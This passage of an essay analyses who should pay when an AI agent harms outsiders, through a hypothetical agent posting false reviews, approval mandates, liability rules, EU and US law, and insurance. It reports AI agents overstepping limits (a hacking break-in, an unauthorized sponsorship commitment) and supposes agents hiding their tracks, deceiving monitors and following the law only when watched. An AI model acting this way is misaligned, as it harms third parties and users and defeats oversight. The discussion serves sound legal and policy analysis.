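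Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, give Anthropic's models similar advice. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. Claude should also hold itself to a higher standard for things it does without instructions than for things it was told to do.

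These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Anthropic concedes this about Claude. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ten months after the company published its rules on pausing and side effects.

### Signed permission to pay

Customers dispute charges, so payment companies need better proof of approval than a click. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to provide it. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

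Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves two signed digital documents: a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. A user who is present sees and approves the final basket, while a user who will be away approves limits in advance and the agent later signs for a specific purchase within them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must first repeat back its understanding of the request, and the user must confirm it, for example with a fingerprint.

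The merchant can then check that the signatures are valid, that the basket is the one it offered, and that the purchase is within the user's limits. If the request is too vague, the merchant can require the user to come back and confirm. The screen where the user approves a mandate must run on ordinary fixed code, not a language model. Other approval requests should work the same way, because this stops an agent from giving the user a misleading description at the last moment.

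Similar checks are reaching consumers. OpenAI's *Release notes* describe a wallet, added to ChatGPT in November 2026, that shows the user the merchant, items, total and card before the agent pays.

A mandate is much better evidence of the user's agreement than the fiftieth click in a coding session, because it concerns one purchase, states the price, and takes some effort to approve. It is also fair to hold the user to it, because the merchant relies on it when sending the goods. But one version of AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after the user approves. In that case, the merchant is trusting the company's word that the user agreed.

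Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that people settling disputes need to know what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. None of this concerns harm to anyone outside the transaction. Suppose the guesthouse owner approves a mandate for a $200 "reputation package" from a marketing firm, and the firm posts 40 false reviews of the rival. The mandate proves that the agent bought the package the owner approved, from the right firm and at the right price, but it doesn't show whether the owner knew what was in the package.

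AP2 lets people define new limits, so someone could add a ban on buying reviews. But the merchant would be responsible for checking the purchase against that ban, and here the merchant is the firm selling the reviews. If the agent writes the reviews itself, there is no purchase and no mandate.

### Asking after the act

No confirmation step will catch every harmful act, so an agent's software should also be able to report one afterwards and give the principal a fixed time to adopt or undo it. Few products offer this. OpenAI comes fairly close by instructing models to document what they did and explain how to reverse it, but its rules don't require the user to choose.

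For the guesthouse, the notice might read:

> We need your decision by 8:00 am on March 11. Without asking you, your agent published 40 one-star reviews of a competing guesthouse. It has no evidence that the reviewers exist. The competitor may be losing guests, and your own bookings since March 3 are about $3,000 above normal. The agent can no longer post reviews. If you choose **Undo**, we will delete the reviews and keep a copy for your records. We will also send you a draft message to the competitor and a list of the extra bookings, so that you can set the money aside. If you choose **Adopt**, the reviews will stay online as your own statements, but you must first name the guests and confirm that they stayed there. If you don't answer by the deadline, we will delete the reviews, and you will still need to decide about the competitor and the money.

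Choosing "Undo" gives the owner good evidence that they repudiated the reviews, though they still have to deal with the $3,000. An owner who chooses "Adopt" has knowingly approved the reviews, and if they invent the guests' names, they have told a new lie. Requiring the names matters because a developer that offered a simple "keep" button would be helping its customers benefit from fraud.

If the owner doesn't answer within two days, the software deletes the reviews by default. This protects the rival without assuming why the owner is silent, since the owner might be in hospital or might be hoping to claim ignorance. The software doesn't have to treat silence as assent, as the law sometimes does. The default also stops the owner from delaying an answer to see how profitable the reviews are. Two days is a compromise, because the rival loses business while the reviews are up. Where the act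 is plainly unlawful and easy to reverse, the software could undo it immediately and tell the owner afterwards.

Owners should still have to answer for the harm done before the deadline, even if they click "Undo". Otherwise, an owner might let the agent try anything, click "Undo" whenever a notice arrived, and keep whatever money had come in.

### Shifting the blame to users

Developers could use confirmation prompts to protect themselves. A prompt takes almost no effort to add, and each click creates a record that the user approved. Adding more prompts lengthens that record but makes users less likely to read each one. A developer that knows about Anthropic's experiment can't seriously claim that a stream of technical prompts produces informed approval.

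Anthropic, by contrast, takes on more of the decision by replacing the user's click with its classifier, and a user whose agent causes harm can point out that the classifier allowed the action. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which leaves them with some of the responsibility.

Approval requests are worth keeping because they give users a chance to stop harm, and the records can protect an owner who said no. But courts need a way to tell how much a particular approval proves, and Anthropic's experiment suggests one. A developer could occasionally show test users a request that they ought to refuse, and measure how many refuse. If only 14% do, approving that kind of request is poor evidence against anybody. If 90% of test users refused to publish the bedbug claim, an owner who approved it would have much less reason to blame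 the developer.

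## Comparing rules for who pays

Suppose the guesthouse owner knows the law and cares only about money. The agent's 40 false reviews earned the owner $12,000 and cost the rival $30,000, and the rival has a 50% chance of tracing them to the owner and suing. The owner can either read the log and say nothing or leave it unopened. Which option is more profitable depends on what the rival has to prove.

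These figures are invented, and they leave out legal fees, reputation and conscience. The owner's expected liability is the chance of a lawsuit, times the chance that the rival wins it, times $30,000. Suppose the rule requires the rival to prove that the owner knew, and the rival could do so 90% of the time against an owner who had read the log. That owner's expected liability is 0.5 × 0.9 × $30,000, or $13,500. If the rival could prove knowledge only 20% of the time against an owner who hadn't read the log, the expected liability falls to $3,000.

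The table does the same for other rules. The numbers in parentheses are the rival's chance of winning once it sues.

| Rule | Owner who reads the log and stays silent | Owner who never looks |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for knowledge or willful blindness | $13,500 (0.9) | $3,000 (0.2) |
| Liable for carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent | $13,500 (0.9) | $9,000 (0.6) |
| Liable regardless of fault | $15,000 (1.0) | $15,000 (1.0) |
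| Liable unless the owner proves reasonable procedures | $7,500 (0.5) | $13,500 (0.9) |
| Presumed to have ratified after keeping the gain despite notice | $13,500 (0.9) | $13,500 (0.9) |
| Must give up the $12,000 gain and nothing more | $6,000 (1.0) | $6,000 (1.0) |

An owner whose expected liability is below $12,000 profits from the reviews on average. Since half of these owners are never sued, a rule that awards rivals their losses cancels the average gain only if rivals win at least 80% of the suits they bring. Disgorgement alone can't cancel it, because an owner who hands over $12,000 half the time still keeps $6,000 on average.

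### Liability only for knowledge

The argument for requiring knowledge is that people should answer for what they chose. An owner who gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing about the reviews did not choose to lie about anyone. The rule also lets people use ordinary software without inspecting everything it does.

This rule's weakness is that owners make the most money by not reading the log. An owner who doesn't read it pays $3,000 on average and keeps $9,000 of the $12,000 gain. One who reads it and stays silent pays $13,500 on average, a loss of $1,500. One who reads it, deletes the reviews and gives the rival the $12,000 breaks even, which is still better than staying silent.

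Defenders can answer that willful blindness is meant to catch such owners, and that better records would make it easier to prove. Whether that answer works depends on how far the 20% chance of proving it could rise. At 40%, the knowledge rule would cost an owner who never looked $6,000, the same as disgorgement. At 80% it would cancel the gain, and above 90% not looking would cost more than looking. Software that records which warnings an owner dismissed might raise the chance well past 40%. Reaching 80% would be much harder, because some owners who never look don't suspect anything. A court that found most of them willfully blind would be imposing strict liability under another name, which is what Judge Bybee accused the majority of doing in *Henderson*.

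### Careless choice and supervision

Under a negligence rule, the owner's liability depends on whether they took reasonable care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish negligent selection (choosing an agent without proper checks) from negligent supervision (failing to monitor or control it). If the agent picks other agents for parts of the job, they expect the claim to be negligent supervision. Both claims concern the owner's duty of care, so it doesn't matter that software has no legal duties.

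The American Law Institute's project page, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes an article that defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable. The article calls negligence the common law's "broadest and most flexible cause of action". That flexibility would also suit a negligence rule for users. A guesthouse might only need a weekly check of whatever the software flags, while a bank would need much more.

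A negligence rule can discourage people from looking for risks. A contributor to a 2026 forum debate, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, points out that the evidence a company gathers about its model's dangers could later prove that releasing the model was negligent. Courts could respond by treating a failure to check as negligent. Even on the table's assumption that they would do so fairly often, an owner who never checks still comes out $3,000 ahead. The rival would also have to overcome the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses.

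Gabison and Xian note that models' tendencies to flatter and deceive can make monitoring unreliable. An owner who believes a convincing false report isn't necessarily careless, and when a careful owner is fooled, the rival bears the loss.

### Liability without fault

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would answer for the algorithm's wrongs as it does for a human employee's. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) also compares AI to an agent whose principal is strictly liable. The guesthouse easily meets Diamantis's test because its owner sets the goal, can stop the agent at any time and receives the bookings.

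The main advantage of such a rule is that the owner gains nothing by not looking, since the expected liability is $15,000 either way, which is more than the gain. Strict liability also affects how many agents people use. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that people who pay only when they are careless have no reason to consider the harm that remains despite reasonable care. An owner who supervises properly could therefore run ten agents under negligence and leave competitors to bear the losses from occasional accidents. Strict liability would make the owner weigh the benefit of the tenth agent against the harm it might cause.

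Critics say this makes careful people pay and could discourage useful work. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary tort law needs only targeted changes, and sees a particular problem with AI systems whose benefits go largely to others. If the people who build or use such a system pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, they may abandon it even when it does more good than harm. This objection is stronger for an agent that looks for new medicines than for one that finds guests for a guesthouse, where the owner gets most of the benefit.

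The forum post would also extend strict liability to crimes. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. One commenter replied that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim on purpose. That objection seems right, but it doesn't count against strict liability in civil cases.

Strict liability can also discourage owners from confessing. An owner who finds the reviews and tells the rival will certainly pay $30,000, instead of having a 50% chance of paying it. Confessing therefore costs them an extra $15,000 on average, unless they find the reviews early enough to prevent much of the damage. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) suggests dividing the damages by the chance of getting caught. Owners who hid the reviews would then owe $60,000 if caught,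 an expected cost of $30,000, while those who came forward would owe $30,000. Hiding the reviews would no longer save money on average, but courts would have to guess how likely the owner was to get away with it.

### Proving reasonable procedures

Under a failure-to-prevent rule, the owner is liable unless they can prove they had reasonable procedures to stop this kind of harm. The UK's fraud offense for large organizations works this way. Supporters like the rule because it puts the burden of proof on whoever has the records and gives businesses a reason to prepare before anything goes wrong. An owner who never looked at what the agent was doing could rarely prove the defense.

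The usual objection is that businesses will buy impressive paperwork, and the forum post has a similar complaint about "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". Another problem is that a good procedure could protect an owner who ignores what it reports. Suppose the guesthouse owner sets up a good weekly report, reads about the reviews in it and does nothing. The owner might well persuade a court that the procedure was reasonable, because it worked. If that argument succeeded half the time, the expected liability would be $7,500, far less than for an owner with no procedure.

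Supporters could reply that following a procedure includes acting on its results, so an owner who ignores a clear warning should lose the defense. Courts could also ask for evidence that a procedure catches harmful acts. A small guesthouse would have to get that evidence from the developer.

### Presuming approval from a kept gain

A presumption of ratification would deal with the owner's silence more directly. This is one possible way to combine the doctrines on ratification, willful ignorance and restitution, not an established proposal. If an owner kept the gain after clear notice of what the agent had done, a court would presume that they had ratified the agent's actions. The owner could rebut this by showing that they promptly stopped the agent, told the people affected and repaid the gain. Clear notice could be a complaint that identified the reviews, or a plain warning from the software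 that the owner had a fair chance to see. The presumption would not apply to an owner in hospital until they came home.

The case for this rule is strongest in week three, when the rival has already found the owner. Under the knowledge rule, an owner who still hasn't opened the log faces an expected liability of $6,000 (20% of $30,000), so ignoring the complaint is cheaper than repaying $12,000. Under the presumption, the rival has to prove only the notice and the kept gain. If it can do that 90% of the time, the expected liability for ignoring the complaint rises to $27,000, well above the $12,000 repayment.

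But an owner can exploit this rule by never checking the agent and repaying only when a rival complains, which leaves the owner no worse off than under disgorgement. This would be riskier if the software's warnings counted as notice. Alternatively, a different rule, such as strict liability, could cover the rival's losses from the start. The presumption would then matter only for claims and penalties that depend on the owner's state of mind.

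The rule might also pressure innocent owners to pay off people who make false complaints, so the rival should still have to prove that the agent posted the reviews and that they were false. An owner who disputes the claim could set the money aside until a court decides.

### Dividing the bill with the developer

So far the owner has paid for everything, even though the developer sold an agent that invents hotel guests. How much the developer should contribute depends on who could have prevented the harm, who had the information to do so, and who can afford to pay.

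| | Before the complaint | After the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer limits what the agent can do; the owner sets its goal and access | The owner can stop the agent, remove the reviews and return the money |
| Information | The developer can learn how the agent behaves for thousands of customers; the owner knows the local business | The owner has the complaint and the log; the developer may have neither |
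| Ability to pay | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |

Yao would place much of the early responsibility on the developer. A user who sets only a goal is like someone who hires an independent contractor, and under US law people generally aren't liable for how a contractor does the work. The user's liability would depend on whether they controlled or knowingly approved what the agent did.

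Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or at least some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks a request for meetings shouldn't authorize a five-figure commitment, and would hold responsible whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending limit or confirmation step.

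The comparison with a human contractor is incomplete because software can't be sued. A contractor owes duties to the public, so a victim who can't sue the client can sue the contractor. With an AI agent, the only other possible defendant is the developer, who may be a hobbyist or may have sold a sensible product to a reckless user.

Gabison and Xian discuss the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. This favors making the developer pay, because users often can't detect a defect in an agent or fix one they find. But developers can't foresee every use of their products, so Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable by default.

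Contracts do little for victims, who never signed them, and they tend to favor whoever wrote them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for US states. The bill includes a finding that leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test the models. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers with the losses caused by their own AI agents.

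It would be fairer to let the rival collect the full $30,000 from either the owner or the developer, who could then divide the loss between themselves. Suppose $20,000 of the loss came before the complaint and $10,000 after it. A court might split the earlier loss equally and charge all of the later loss to the owner, so the owner would pay $20,000 and the developer $10,000. The equal split is arbitrary, and the owner should pay less of the earlier loss if the agent's reports concealed the reviews, or more if the owner had turned off a safeguard that would have blocked them.

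### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict liability to part of this problem. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof that they were careless. It covers products that businesses put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and so can a business that develops an agent for its own use.

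Suppose an agent that runs the guesthouse's heating turns off the ventilation to save money, and carbon monoxide makes a guest ill. If the agent was defective, its developer must compensate the guest. The developer owes the same amount even if the owner ignored a warning, because another person's conduct doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. The developer also can't rely on a contract that limits its liability.

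The directive also makes the guest's case easier to prove. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must make a similar presumption if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the guest shows that a defect is likely. Developers can rebut these presumptions, and they can generally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect.

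The rival would get nothing under the directive. Only human beings can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for business, or the loss of non-business data. Lost bookings don't qualify, and the guests who paid the false $400 bills couldn't claim either, because they lost only money. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it may not help the victims of some hobbyists' agents.

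Member countries have until December 9 to put the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another twelve countries had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. The countries also differ on details. Finland, for instance, will not allow the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect.

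The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026, and that Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and doesn't give someone like the rival a claim for damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with the Socialist member Brando Benifei, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

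### American proposals

The American Law Institute, whose restatements summarize much of the US law discussed so far, is working on principles of civil liability for AI. It chose principles over a restatement because courts have decided too few AI cases to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, leaving defamation and other harms to separate work, so it could help the guest with carbon monoxide poisoning but not the rival.

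Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) reported in May that the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* was still in development and that its topics included how to divide liability among model developers, businesses that deploy AI, and end users. The project lists a meeting of advisers on June 26, 2026. Judges may find the section on dividing liability useful well beyond physical injury cases.

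Congress has many proposals but has passed none. After the Hugging Face break-in, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* says the senators want to give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. The bill could close the gap that the Ninth Circuit's *Perplexity* ruling may have left when an agent breaks into a rival's booking system unasked. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

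Other proposals concentrate on developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective designs and would override state law only where the two conflict. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft with a similar purpose. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the draft might override California's ban on blaming the AI. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm, so that liability would not apply to 40 false reviews.

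Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

It would have been better if the agent had never posted the reviews. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should require agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would serve their users. (Ramakrishnan also co-leads the American Law Institute's project.) O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to read laws in ordinary language, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases, whereas earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few laws into code.

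Their main concern is government, where an agent without legal limits might carry out orders that a human official would refuse, and where immunity often protects the state from lawsuits. They accept that liability for users and developers is useful, and present their proposal as a complement to it. A guesthouse is a much less dangerous setting, and the legal question is easier there because a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake consumer reviews, including those written by AI, since October 2024.

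O'Keefe, posting as Cullen (2022), had already explained in *Law-Following AI 4* why liability alone might fail. An agent that wants to protect its user from liability can either obey the law or avoid detection. In the guesthouse example, an agent that covered its tracks might cut the rival's chance of finding the owner from 50% to 10%. The expected cost of strict liability would then fall from $15,000 to $3,000, and the reviews would be profitable again. O'Keefe adds that an agent able to predict lawsuits must already be able to judge what is illegal, so having it follow the law directly would be simpler.

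Critics doubt that developers can make this last. An agent might follow the law during tests and break it when nobody is watching, and a company could then use the good test results to defend itself. The experiments by Lee and colleagues give the critics some support, because agents often broke rules they had written down. It can also be hard to decide what counts as illegal. A harsh but honest post about the rival might be lawful in one country and defamatory in another, and an agent that refused everything doubtful would not be very useful.

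An imperfect law-following agent would still prevent some harm, provided that liability remained for the rest. But owners would also have better reason to trust their agents. If false reviews became very rare, an owner who dismissed a complaint as a competitor's trick would be more believable, and the competitor would find it harder to prove willful blindness. A rule that depends on the owner's knowledge would therefore protect fewer victims as agents improved, while strict liability would work as before.

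### Insurance and users who cannot pay

The calculations so far assume an owner with $30,000. An owner with $5,000 can't lose more than that, so with a 50% chance of a lawsuit, strict liability costs them only $2,500 on average. To cancel a $12,000 gain at the same odds, the owner must have at least $24,000 to lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A business owner can also create the problem deliberately by running the agent through a company with almost no assets, as one commenter in the forum debate predicted people would do.

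Compulsory insurance is the obvious answer, and another commenter pointed out that drivers already have to buy it. If one agent in 1,000 caused a $30,000 loss each year, insurance would cost an average of $30 per agent per year, plus the insurer's expenses. Insurers could also charge less for agents that can't publish under invented names or that keep reliable logs. But nobody knows whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 50, because the published tests measure cheating in general rather than harm to outsiders. Insurers may refuse cover because of that uncertainty. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to their business policies.

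What the rival has to prove also affects whether an insurer will pay. Business liability policies in the US commonly cover claims for disparaging another company's products or services, but exclude statements that the policyholder knew were false. To win on trade libel, the rival may have to prove that the owner knew the statement was false, which would let the insurer refuse to pay. If the owner has no money, the rival could win and collect nothing. Strict liability avoids this because the rival doesn't have to prove that the owner knew anything. A presumption of ratification could cause the same problem if insurers treated presumed approval as knowledge, so a statute creating one should provide that it doesn't affect the victim's claim on the policy.

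Insurance is also an argument against strict liability. According to one article summarized by the American Law Institute, supporters overlook how much broader liability would raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. Liability insurance has to pay for lawyers and investigations as well as victims, while people who insure themselves against injury can simply claim on their own policy. This is a good argument for medical bills, which many victims' own insurance already covers. But few guesthouses insure themselves against a competitor's lies, so without liability the harmed rival would probably bear the whole loss.

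Making developers pay is another way to provide insurance. A developer with 10,000 customers can add the expected cost to its subscription price without having to check whether each customer has bought a policy. This doesn't work if the developer goes bankrupt or if the user built the agent from free software. When the liable companies are insolvent, the EU directive lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

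The hardest user to insure is someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who was anonymous and ran free software at home. A policy would have been useless to Shambaugh unless he could find out who held it. Cars have license plates for this reason, and in Britain a fund paid for by motor insurers compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. AI agents could carry identifiers, and the companies that sell access to models could pay into a similar fund, though an operator running a model on their own computer could avoid both.
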